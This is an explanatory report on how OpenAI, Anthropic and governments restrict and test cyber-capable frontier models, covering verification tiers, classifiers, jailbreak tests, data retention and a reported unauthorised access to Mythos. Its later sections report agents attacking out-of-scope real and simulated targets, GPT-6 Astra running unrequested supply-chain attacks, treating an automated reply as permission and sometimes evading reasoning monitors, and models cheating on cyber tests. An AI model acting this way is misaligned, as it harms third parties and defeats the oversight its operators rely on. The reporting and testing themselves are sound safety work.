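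The 2.0% for Daybreak Blue is perhaps the most informative number. Removing the outer filters barely increased the share of these requests that the model completed, so the model's own training must account for nearly all the refusals. Blue is useful for work that only the filters were blocking, such as investigating a break-in, but a professional penetration tester would get little from it.

OpenAI's skill tests produced much closer results. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits and at finding new flaws and judging their severity. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on a test that combined finding flaws with writing reports, which OpenAI thinks was because GPT-5.6-Cyber's reports were sometimes too short. GPT-5.6 Sol also did better on a harder exploit-writing test with a limit of 300 turns, although its lead narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600.

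One result has outside confirmation. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. An attacker could have combined them. Google fixed the problem and listed it in the public CVE catalogue.

OpenAI also published the responses to one request at four levels of access. The user asked for a tool to bypass a Mac's password store and read the browser's cookies, which can keep a person logged in to websites. GPT-5.6-Cyber supplied it. GPT-5.6 Sol refused under both ordinary safeguards and Daybreak Blue, and GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused. In May, OpenAI had said its safeguards would continue to block credential theft, even for verified defenders. A thief could use this tool to steal credentials, but a penetration tester may need to show that such theft is possible.

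Some defenders will benefit from these models without applying for access. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that OpenAI is letting companies such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike build the models into security products and use them in client work. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* adds Sophos and Cloudflare. OpenAI then has to rely on those companies to know who their customers are.

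### Astra's staged release

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber "High" for cybersecurity, one level below Critical. It rated GPT-6 Astra Critical and considered that model too dangerous to give immediately to everyone it had already verified. The plan OpenAI published on 1 September opened Astra's advanced cyber functions first to a few "alpha testers" and later to Daybreak Blue, while the public version refused such work.

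OpenAI declined to name the testers, but a spokesperson described them as people and organisations that protect critical infrastructure (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). They included the US government and some companies already in Trusted Access. OpenAI said it would widen access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration", but it gave no date or measurable condition.

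Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged these limits would delay some legitimate defensive work. A defender who had passed every check OpenAI required in August could still have no access to the best model in September. OpenAI was choosing users for a Critical model much as Anthropic had for Glasswing.

OpenAI had a newer specialist model by late November. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists scores of 61% for "GPT-6 Cyber" and 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 on a cybersecurity benchmark. Each developer's models attempted different tasks on that benchmark, so the scores are poor evidence about which model is better.

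### Fable and Mythos

OpenAI trained its Cyber models separately to make them more willing to help, whereas Anthropic mostly changed the safeguards around a single model. In June, Anthropic released that model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted, went first to Glasswing members.

When Fable's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers it and the user is told. Anthropic reported that this fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions, though it had set the classifiers to be cautious and knew they would catch harmless requests. In Anthropic's tests, which did not include attempts to evade the safeguards, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive cyber tasks.

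Public users lose very little outside the restricted subjects. On a benchmark of scientific computing tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. Security researchers lose far more, because the safeguards block the work that needs the stronger model. Under this arrangement, the public model can still write exploits if someone gets past its safeguards.

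Google has restricted access as well, to Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber and initially to Gemini 4 Argon.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic began taking applications from security professionals in April. Its first form, *Cyber Use Case*, was for users whose legitimate work its safeguards had blocked. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, published a researcher's account of being blocked by Claude in the morning and approved by Anthropic that afternoon.

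For its first six months, the Cyber Verification Program had one level of access and covered only the Opus and Sonnet models, which are weaker than Mythos. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* divides blocked activity into two groups. Approval unblocked "high risk dual use" work, such as developing security tools that attack systems, but not activities with almost no defensive purpose, such as writing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay.

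In October Anthropic added Mythos and created three tiers. The table compares them with the two that OpenAI introduced in August.

| Tier | Who can apply | What Anthropic or OpenAI looks for | Work it opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals and organisations | Verified identity, a secure account, authorised defensive work | Code review, malware analysis, responding to attacks |
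| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Individuals and organisations | The same, plus a need for advanced research or testing | Exploit development and security testing |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | Verified identity and a description of the work | Malware analysis, responding to attacks, confirming flaws |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 75 users | Evidence of an established testing team | Penetration testing and exploit development |
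| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authority to test critical systems, reviewed with the US government | Testing of power grids, flight systems and similar targets |

An individual applying for Defense Access needs a passport or other government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic aims to answer these applications within two days, and rejected applicants can apply again after seven days.

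Red Team Access requires much more evidence. A company's in-house team must document its security programme, for example with a recognised certificate or the cybersecurity section of an annual report. It must name its leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also show its skill through professional certifications, published work or a redacted test report.

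A penetration-testing firm can instead qualify with a single credential, such as recent credit for finding a flaw listed in the CVE catalogue. A small firm without one must have been registered for at least a year and have at least two certified testers, public information about its services and proof of recent work. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in a public register, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. It aims to decide within two weeks, but in early December reviews were taking longer because of high demand.

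The separate approval for work on behalf of customers matters most to testing firms, since that work is their whole business. In October, Anthropic was already accepting applications from firms whose staff run the model and give clients only finished work. By December it was also considering defensive products whose customers cannot prompt the model or see its raw output, but it had not opened applications for products that let customers prompt the model.

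### Vetted access for life scientists

Fable's restrictions on biology are broader than those on security. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but at Fable 5's launch it diverted most requests about biology and chemistry to the weaker model. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported that AI researchers objected. Anthropic had promoted the model's ability to speed up drug discovery but kept most of that ability from the public.

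Anthropic's reason was a test in which several models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The virus was of the kind used to carry gene therapies into cells. Mythos-class models beat specialist protein models without task-specific training, and Anthropic feared that somebody could use the same skill to design a dangerous virus. Shell assembly is the simplest kind of viral trait to predict, so the result is only an early sign of that danger.

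The possible benefits are large too. Anthropic says that its protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of their work about tenfold, and that 9 of 14 protein targets yielded strong candidates for drug design. The company was still investigating those candidates.

In June it planned a separate programme for a small number of researchers from different life-science organisations. They would get Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards. The Cyber Verification Program does the reverse for security professionals and leaves the biology safeguards in place. A vaccine researcher doesn't need to write exploits, and granting the two kinds of access separately limits what a dishonest user could do.

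In September, the consultancy IntuitionLabs (2026) described Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program as invite-only. By late November, Anthropic was inviting applications from life-science researchers. The cybersecurity programme had already made the same change.

Proving a legitimate purpose is probably harder in biology than in cybersecurity. The owner of a server can give written permission for an attack on it, which a reviewer can ask to see. Nobody owns a virus in the same sense, so a reviewer has to judge the researcher, the institution and the project.

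When researchers without special access ask Fable a question, it may pass the question to a weaker model, which may answer differently than Fable would. IntuitionLabs advises these researchers to record which model answered and when, and to repeat any important analysis. Otherwise they could mistake the effect of a filter change for a scientific result.

### Whether verification is fairer than invitation

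OpenAI has argued that its system is fairer than a list of chosen partners. In April it promised "clear, objective criteria and methods", such as identity checks, and said it wanted to avoid deciding arbitrarily who could use the tools for legitimate work. Fouad Matin, a researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. Axios contrasted this with Anthropic's narrower release of Mythos Preview.

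Willison pointed out that anyone who wanted OpenAI's best security tools still had to fill in an extra Google form, and this did not seem to him very different from Glasswing.

An ID check is objective because two honest reviewers checking the same passport should reach the same answer. But a passport shows only who somebody is, and a criminal can have a genuine one. To learn whether an applicant will use an exploit responsibly, the developer has to judge their work, their employer and their reasons, and two honest reviewers could easily disagree about those. Access decisions depend more on this kind of judgement as the models become more dangerous, so they depend on it most in the top tier.

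At the lower tiers, applications are much fairer than invitations. An independent researcher or the volunteer maintainer of a small project can apply, which Glasswing did not allow. Applicants know roughly what they have to show and can try again with better evidence. If someone asks for too much access, Anthropic gives them the highest tier they qualify for while it reviews the rest of the request. The July version of its programme also included an appeal form, because Anthropic expected to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake.

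Published criteria can still favour some groups. A large company can easily show an annual report, a security certificate or a bug bounty programme that has paid outsiders for a year. A skilled tester who started a business six months ago fails Anthropic's test for small firms, unless the firm already has a recognised credential. Independent researchers cannot enter Anthropic's two higher tiers. OpenAI accepts individuals for Daybreak Red, but its August announcement does not list the evidence they need. Anthropic, which began with invitations, is now more open than OpenAI about the evidence it requires.

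Even a well-qualified applicant may be refused for reasons outside their control. Anthropic considers an organisation's legal environment, the chance that somebody could compel it to hand over its access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* reports that OpenAI was tightening access for "high-risk entities and jurisdictions". Yubico sells security keys and so has an interest in stricter login rules, but it has little reason to invent that detail. These limits are sensible if a hostile government could force a company to share its account, but they also leave honest defenders in the affected countries with weaker tools, even if they can prove their identity.

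Delay matters too, because an attack can continue while an application is under review. In July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test that went wrong, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models in its defence. Forlini reports that the models refused and Hugging Face turned to an open-source Chinese model. Defense Access is meant for this sort of work, but defenders would do better to apply before they need it, because an organisation that applies after discovering a break-in could wait two days even if Anthropic meets its target.

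The companies also make money from the customers they approve. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and argues that selective access lets both developers sell their strongest models while keeping them from criminals. Forlini adds that OpenAI sees sales for defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. A security vendor with access may be able to build a product that its rivals can't match, so a vendor that is refused access can lose customers as well as being less protected.

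None of this proves that either company favours its best customers. Outsiders could test for favouritism if the companies published how many applications they received and refused at each tier, by organisation size and country, with the main reasons for refusal. Neither company's programme pages give those numbers.

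## The controls on restricted users, and where they have failed

Four things can still go wrong after a developer approves a user. The user may be dishonest and have hidden it. A criminal may steal an honest user's account. A contractor who works for the developer or for a member may be careless with access or share it. Someone may steal the model's weights, in which case account controls no longer help. Developers use several controls against these threats, but none covers all four.

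### Vetting and contracts

Vetting mainly keeps out people who cannot prove who they are or why they need the model. The evidence required depends on the tier, but OpenAI may ask any applicant about their organisation, its security skills, the defensive work it plans and the workspace it will use. A paid contract does not guarantee access to the most permissive model.

Such questions can expose a fake company or a vague purpose. They are much less useful against a real security professional who plans to misuse the model, because that person can answer most of them truthfully. The answers also go out of date, since an approved user may later change jobs or fall out with an employer.

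OpenAI's contract allows approved users to work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell or share their access, or give outside customers access. By August OpenAI was letting selected security companies build its models into products, so the ban on customer access does not cover everyone.

OpenAI also tells organisations to keep a separate workspace for internal security work. A company that ran its public chatbot in the same workspace could accidentally give strangers the more permissive settings.

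A contract gives the developer grounds to close an account or sue. That probably deters companies with a reputation to lose, but someone using a stolen account never agreed to the terms. The most important term requires users to have permission from the target's owner. It is also the hardest to enforce, because the developer usually cannot tell whether they have it.

### Account security and the version supplied

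Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the misuse Anthropic saw in the months before September 2026 involved credentials stolen from business customers. The passkeys and other phishing-resistant logins that OpenAI and Anthropic require make credentials harder to steal, because the user has no password to type into a fake website.

Strong logins do not help if an attacker controls a computer where the user is already logged in, or if an employee deliberately shares access. They also do not protect API keys, the long secret codes that programs commonly use to connect to a model. Anyone who copies a key, for example from a shared file, may be able to use it.

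The version of the model a user receives limits the damage that a dishonest member or an account thief can do. Someone who steals an ordinary Fable account still faces Fable's stricter safeguards. Claude Security is narrower still, because it returns only flaws and suggested fixes. Help Net Security reports that Claude Enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 through it without joining the Cyber Verification Program. A thief who took over such an account could still read a list of flaws in the company's code.

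Members never hold the weights, but rules for members don't prevent attacks on the developer. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) reports that researchers at Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems and reached some sales, human resources and IT data, including Slack messages and pay details.

Anthropic said that the researchers did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations. It added that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the route the same day. AiSeek is a news aggregator and relied on a single source, so its report is weak evidence about how well Anthropic protects its weights.

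### Refusals and classifiers

Once a user is logged in, the developer can check each request. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes classifiers that, in addition to the model's own refusals, check the answer as the model writes it. In higher-risk cases, the classifiers can pause the answer while a larger model reviews the conversation. If the larger model flags the answer as breaking the rules, the user never sees it. OpenAI adds that "no single safeguard is sufficient" against determined misuse.

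These checks apply to whoever is using the account, so they can stop both a dishonest member and a thief. But developers relax them for the users they trust most, so a stolen high-tier account has weaker filters than an ordinary one and is more useful to an attacker.

When Fable 5.2's filters block a request, a weaker model answers it. Anthropic now chooses that model by subject, using Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Claude Opus 5 for biology. The fallback still gives honest users some help while denying attackers the strongest model's answer.

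Anthropic has also made its filters interrupt people less. In its early testing, Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust. The drop in blocks isn't enough to show this, because blocks would also fall if the classifiers missed more harmful requests. Checking the claim requires sending harmful requests and counting how many get through.

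OpenAI has published results from a test of that kind, using its own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI ran the test itself and had a product to launch.

Two days later, in Astra's system card, OpenAI explained how it builds its fixed jailbreak tests. Other AI models write the prompts, with instructions to defeat past GPT models. Older models score badly partly because the test targets their weaknesses, so the gap between 59% and 91.5% looks bigger than it would on a neutral set. But half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to create Astra's training data, so Astra's score does not come only from training against the same attacker.

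OpenAI ran these tests on the model alone, without the classifiers that protect the public service, so real users face more obstacles than the score reflects. Most of their requests are also ordinary, so the 8.5% failure rate does not mean that Astra mishandles 8.5% of cybersecurity questions.

A fixed list of prompts also cannot show what happens when an attacker keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of eight would work is about 51%. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses one request will probably refuse a similar one. OpenAI tested persistence separately, using attackers that adjusted to the model's answers, and counted the model as successful only if it withstood every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models, though OpenAI again tested it without the production safeguards.

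Developers also search for universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip, to run automated attacks against GPT-5.6, mainly to find such jailbreaks. Anthropic said its testing of Fable 5 found none, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. Failing to find one is stronger evidence that none exists if the testers searched hard and skillfully.

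On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone. It released Fable 5 a week later. The US government's order that month to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 arose from a concern about safeguards.

### Logging, review and suspension

A developer can detect some misuse only by looking at many requests together, because an attacker can split a job into tasks that each look harmless and spread them over several sessions or accounts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as examples of campaigns that a check on one request can miss.

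Since 9 June, Anthropic has required that prompts and answers for Mythos-class models, including Fable, be stored for 30 days. By default, none of its staff can read business customers' stored conversations. If an automated system flags a conversation, one of a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and the access is recorded in a log that the reviewer cannot change. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a safety system has flagged it or the law requires keeping it. Anthropic's *API and data retention* sets a two-year limit for flagged sessions.

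OpenAI reviews the whole account when it detects suspicious activity. The wider pattern of requests can help distinguish a security researcher from a criminal. If a customer that normally examines its own code suddenly sent many requests about somebody else's network, that would be a strong warning that the account had been stolen.

A dishonest penetration tester is much harder to catch, because a tester's normal work already looks like an attack, so the developer may have to ask for the written permission for a particular test. Logs of members' accounts also do not cover a contractor who reaches the model by another route.

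The model itself can also cause harm by attacking something its user never asked it to attack. OpenAI uses automated monitors to read Astra's written reasoning and stop actions that look unauthorised. In OpenAI's tests, however, Astra was less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating thoughts, and it could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. Records of Astra's actions are still useful in such cases, but its written reasoning is less dependable evidence than GPT-5.6 Sol's was.

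If a review finds misuse, the developer can suspend the account. This works against a dishonest member or someone using a stolen account, but only if someone notices the misuse before the user has saved what they wanted.

### Monitoring against confidentiality

Logs that help a developer catch attackers can also put defenders at risk. If a bank asks a model to examine its payment software, the logs will contain the bank's code and descriptions of unfixed flaws, perhaps with working exploits. A criminal who stole a month of such logs covering many banks could learn of these flaws without access to the model.

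Many customers have insisted on zero data retention, which leaves the developer almost nothing to inspect later. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that OpenAI's safety checks for these customers assess each interaction separately. A classifier can still block a single dangerous answer, but the developer cannot look back for patterns across interactions.

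Anthropic initially prioritized monitoring. Forrester reports that the 30-day retention rule overrode customers' existing zero-retention agreements. The short period limits how much a thief could take, and data from customers using Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform stays in the cloud provider's environment. But flagged sessions may stay on file much longer, and in security work those are probably the most likely to describe an exploitable flaw.

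Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found the rule hard to accept. On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 customers, including large US banks. A customer can keep its logs in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan recent activity for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and send warnings to the customer's security staff, so no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations.

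This should work well when the customer is honest, because a bank, for example, would want to stop a criminal from using its account. If the organisation is dishonest, those who receive the warning may be the ones misusing the model. The same problem can arise in a small firm where one person both uses the model and reviews the alerts. Anthropic would then need another way to learn of the misuse, but its announcement leaves the response to the customer.

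OpenAI previewed a different system, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. It looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without showing its staff the underlying text, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* reported that OpenAI planned to start the rollout and publish a technical paper in September.

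OpenAI's design is better suited to catching a dishonest organisation, because OpenAI receives the warning itself. But it may not be able to tell from the warning alone whether the activity is an authorised test or a real attack. It would then have to ask the customer for evidence, suspend a customer that might be innocent, or wait.

In September, Anthropic promised that eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 without retention until its new system was ready. That system was still in private beta in November, according to Webtekno's *Anthropic, Yeni Claude Fable 5.2 ve Mythos 5.2 Modellerini Tanıttı*. Late that month, the general rule for Fable and Mythos remained 30 days of retention unless Anthropic expressly authorised an exception. For the eligible customers, Anthropic gave up part of its monitoring before the replacement was available, although it had called that monitoring necessary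 in June.

### The unauthorised access to Mythos

The best-known failure of restricted access happened during Project Glasswing's first weeks. On 21 April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview without permission. SiliconANGLE (2026) relayed the claim that the group gained access on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model, and had used it regularly since.

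One unnamed person said the group was not using Mythos for cybersecurity, and nobody outside the group appears to have confirmed this. The claim that the group had access has better support, because Bloomberg also saw screenshots and a live demonstration.

The group reportedly gained access through Anthropic's suppliers. The Next Web reports that an employee of an Anthropic contractor appears to have helped the group. According to Fortune (2026), the group also used information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, a company that helps train AI models. Fortune added on 23 April that the group reportedly still had access.

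Anthropic confirmed much less, saying it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* explains that such vendors help Anthropic develop its models. The company had found no sign of a breach beyond the vendor's environment and no compromise of its own systems. VKTR noted that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether they had used the model's offensive abilities or whether their access had been removed.

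Anthropic does not appear to have published its findings or listed what it changed. It set security requirements for new Glasswing members in June and rules on staff devices and logins in October, but did not present either as a response to this case. Those rules apply to organisations that want to use the model, whereas the reported route went through a company that helped to build it.

If the reports are right, the group would have gained access however carefully Anthropic chose Glasswing's members, and even if members such as Apple and JPMorganChase followed every rule. Anthropic needed to limit which contractors could reach Mythos, monitor their use as closely as members' use, and close old access routes after the leak at Mercor. It may have done some of this, but if the group had two weeks of regular use, the monitoring of that environment was poor.

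Authorised tests of reduced-safeguards models have also harmed outside systems, including those of three organisations described in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026). Suppliers mattered there too, because a supplier that works on many tests can repeat one mistake in all of them. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September Anthropic had found four tests in which its models reached the open internet, and that the same outside partner had built all four.

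### How the risk grows with the number of users

Even a very reliable set of controls will probably fail somewhere if enough people have access. Suppose each user has a chance *p* of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others. With *n* users, the chance that none is compromised that year is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The rates in this table are invented for illustration and do not come from any real programme.

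| Users | Chance of at least one breach if each user's yearly risk is 1 in 10,000 | If each user's yearly risk is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2% | 18% |
| 2,500 | 22% | 92% |
| 10,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |

At the lower rate, the programme with 2,500 users would have one breach every four years on average, and the programme with 10,000 users would have one a year. A developer that quadruples its number of users has to cut each user's risk to a quarter to keep the expected number of breaches the same.

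The estimated risk of a breach also depends on whether "user" means an organisation or a person. If Glasswing's roughly 200 organisations each filled the 25 places that Specialized Access allows, 5,000 people would have access. At an annual risk of 1 in 10,000 per person, the chance of at least one breach in a year would be about 39%, compared with 2% if each organisation counted as one user.

The assumption of independence leaves out failures that affect many users at once. Colleagues share an employer's network, and different companies may rely on the same login service. In an extreme case, the only risk to all 10,000 users would be a breach of one shared service, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. The yearly chance of any breach would then be 0.01% instead of 63%, but a breach would expose all 10,000 accounts. The average number of compromised accounts per year is one in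 both cases.

Attackers will also look for the member with the weakest security, and they may try harder as the model becomes more capable, so last year's rate could be a poor guide to next year's. The calculation also leaves out suppliers, although the reported access to Mythos came through one, and it counts a breach that the developer stops within an hour the same as one that lasts two weeks.

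## How government institutes test dangerous models

Governments mostly get evaluation access, which lets their testers run a restricted model on their own exercises but not use it for operational work. The testers normally have no say in who else gets the model and cannot stop the developer from releasing it.

### What testers measure

Abilities and safeguards need separate tests, often on different versions of a model. If a tester asks the public version for an exploit and gets nothing, the model may have been unable to write one or may have refused. Developers therefore often supply a version with reduced safeguards for ability tests. The result shows what a user could do if the safeguards failed, for instance because of a jailbreak. For safeguard tests, the developer leaves the filters on and the testers try to get past them.

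*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 announcement from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes how long UK AISI's testers took to find universal jailbreaks. They needed only minutes for one generation of models but several hours for a later one, roughly 40 times as long. Every system they tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass.

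A model's test score can understate or overstate its ability. AISI found that models look more capable when testers let them use more computing power, so a test with a low limit can understate what a determined attacker would get. It also found models cheating in all of its cyber ability tests, which can inflate their scores. A model could also do badly on purpose, and in 2025 the institute compared ten methods of detecting this. Testers therefore have to read the records of what a model did as well as count its successes.

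### The American centre

The Biden administration set up the American testing centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements covered joint safety assessments and research on reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

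On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the government had also renegotiated the earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The agreements let the centre test models before and after public release. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards.

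Staff from other agencies can take part in the tests. They give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that the centre convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. This is useful because a realistic question about a weapon or a government network may be secret, and an official could not enter a secret question into a model on a company's ordinary servers.

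All of this testing is voluntary. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted in May that the centre had no permanent legal standing and that Congress had passed none of the draft bills that would give it one. In Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft said the work would include testing the company's models and assessing their safeguards. Neither she nor NIST mentioned a power to block a release.

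By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, but it appears to have published reports on only a small share of them. It wrote two reports with UK AISI in late 2024, on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. In the summer of 2026 the two institutes also published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that they could test without an agreement with its developer because its weights are open. They found it less capable at cyber tasks than the leading American closed models.

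The US centre then stopped publishing, and in August members of Congress began asking why. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes a small centre with an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent leader. The government hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months.

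Two former officials, speaking anonymously, also told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that officials could now alter or play down findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Outsiders are unlikely to detect interference while the centre publishes nothing.

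The US government's classified work is even harder to check. A June 2026 executive order created a secret assessment of models' cyber abilities. This became part of a voluntary framework, which the White House finalised in August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The NSA sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that nobody outside can catch a mistake, and proposes that federally funded research centres with security clearance act as assessors. These centres don't depend on money from the developers, so they would have little reason to favour them.

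### The British institute

UK AISI also depends on voluntary access, but it has more money and publishes far more. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that it has £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical staff, including researchers hired from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It can pay staff more than standard government rates. The institute works with Anthropic and OpenAI. It signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and in May 2026 it began a partnership with Microsoft that covers dangerous abilities and safeguards.

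When the institute finds a weakness, it tells the developer, which can fix it before many people use the model. It also publishes some of its findings. Its Frontier AI Trends Report deliberately makes no policy recommendations, so ministers and companies have to decide what to do about the results.

Reports from government institutes let readers compare rival companies' models on the same tasks. UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 on 95 short cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, such as finding flaws in web applications and working out what a compiled program does, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. On the expert tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a comparison that neither company's own tests could have made as convincingly. The gap is probably too small to rank the two, but the result is important for judging restricted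 access because OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards while Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview.

An institute can test a model before its release and publish the results afterwards. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* reports that UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra but published the results on 1 December, two weeks after OpenAI released the model. The institute gave its findings to the prime minister shortly before publishing them.

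The institute also has to replace its tests as models become too capable for them. It had planned to use its hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, for several months, but its head, Henry de Zoete, said models got through it when the institute first tried them. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the next version will have stronger barriers between parts of the network and two starting points, one inside and one outside. According to Help Net Security, the existing test also did not measure how much a model could help a human attacker. A model that scores low when run unaided could therefore still make a skilled criminal much faster.

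### From access to report: GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI's September 2026 work on GPT-6 Astra tested the model's behaviour more than its skill. The institute examined whether the model would attack systems its instructions did not allow it to attack. It had good reason to run this test in a simulation, because an earlier evaluation with a live internet connection had gone wrong.

In that earlier evaluation, the agents (models that carry out many steps on their own) had to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a piece of data. OpenAI says the instructions listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope. UK AISI turned on internet access so the agents could download tools, as a human attacker would, and turned off the cyber classifiers on OpenAI's model.

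AISI ran the challenge 122 times across several models. It found that an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. SecurityBrief UK reports that the institute then tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring to stop agents that leave the permitted area. It also began reviewing its test designs so that containment would not depend on the model's good behaviour.

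OpenAI gave the institute access to Astra before the model's public release began on 3 September. The institute switched off the model's cyber classifiers and placed it in a simulated environment so that no attack could reach a live system. It gave the model a security task with a defined scope and looked for attacks outside that scope. It also ran two earlier OpenAI models for comparison.

The main measure was how often a model completed a supply-chain attack, meaning an attack that reaches its victims through software they rely on. Nobody had asked for one. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the results:

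| Model | Runs with a completed out-of-scope supply-chain attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

To test whether Astra had misunderstood vague instructions, UK AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets, so unclear wording does not explain all of its behaviour.

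Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking may be a partial improvement, since a human supervisor could have refused, but it would offer little protection in a company that leaves agents running overnight with automatic replies.

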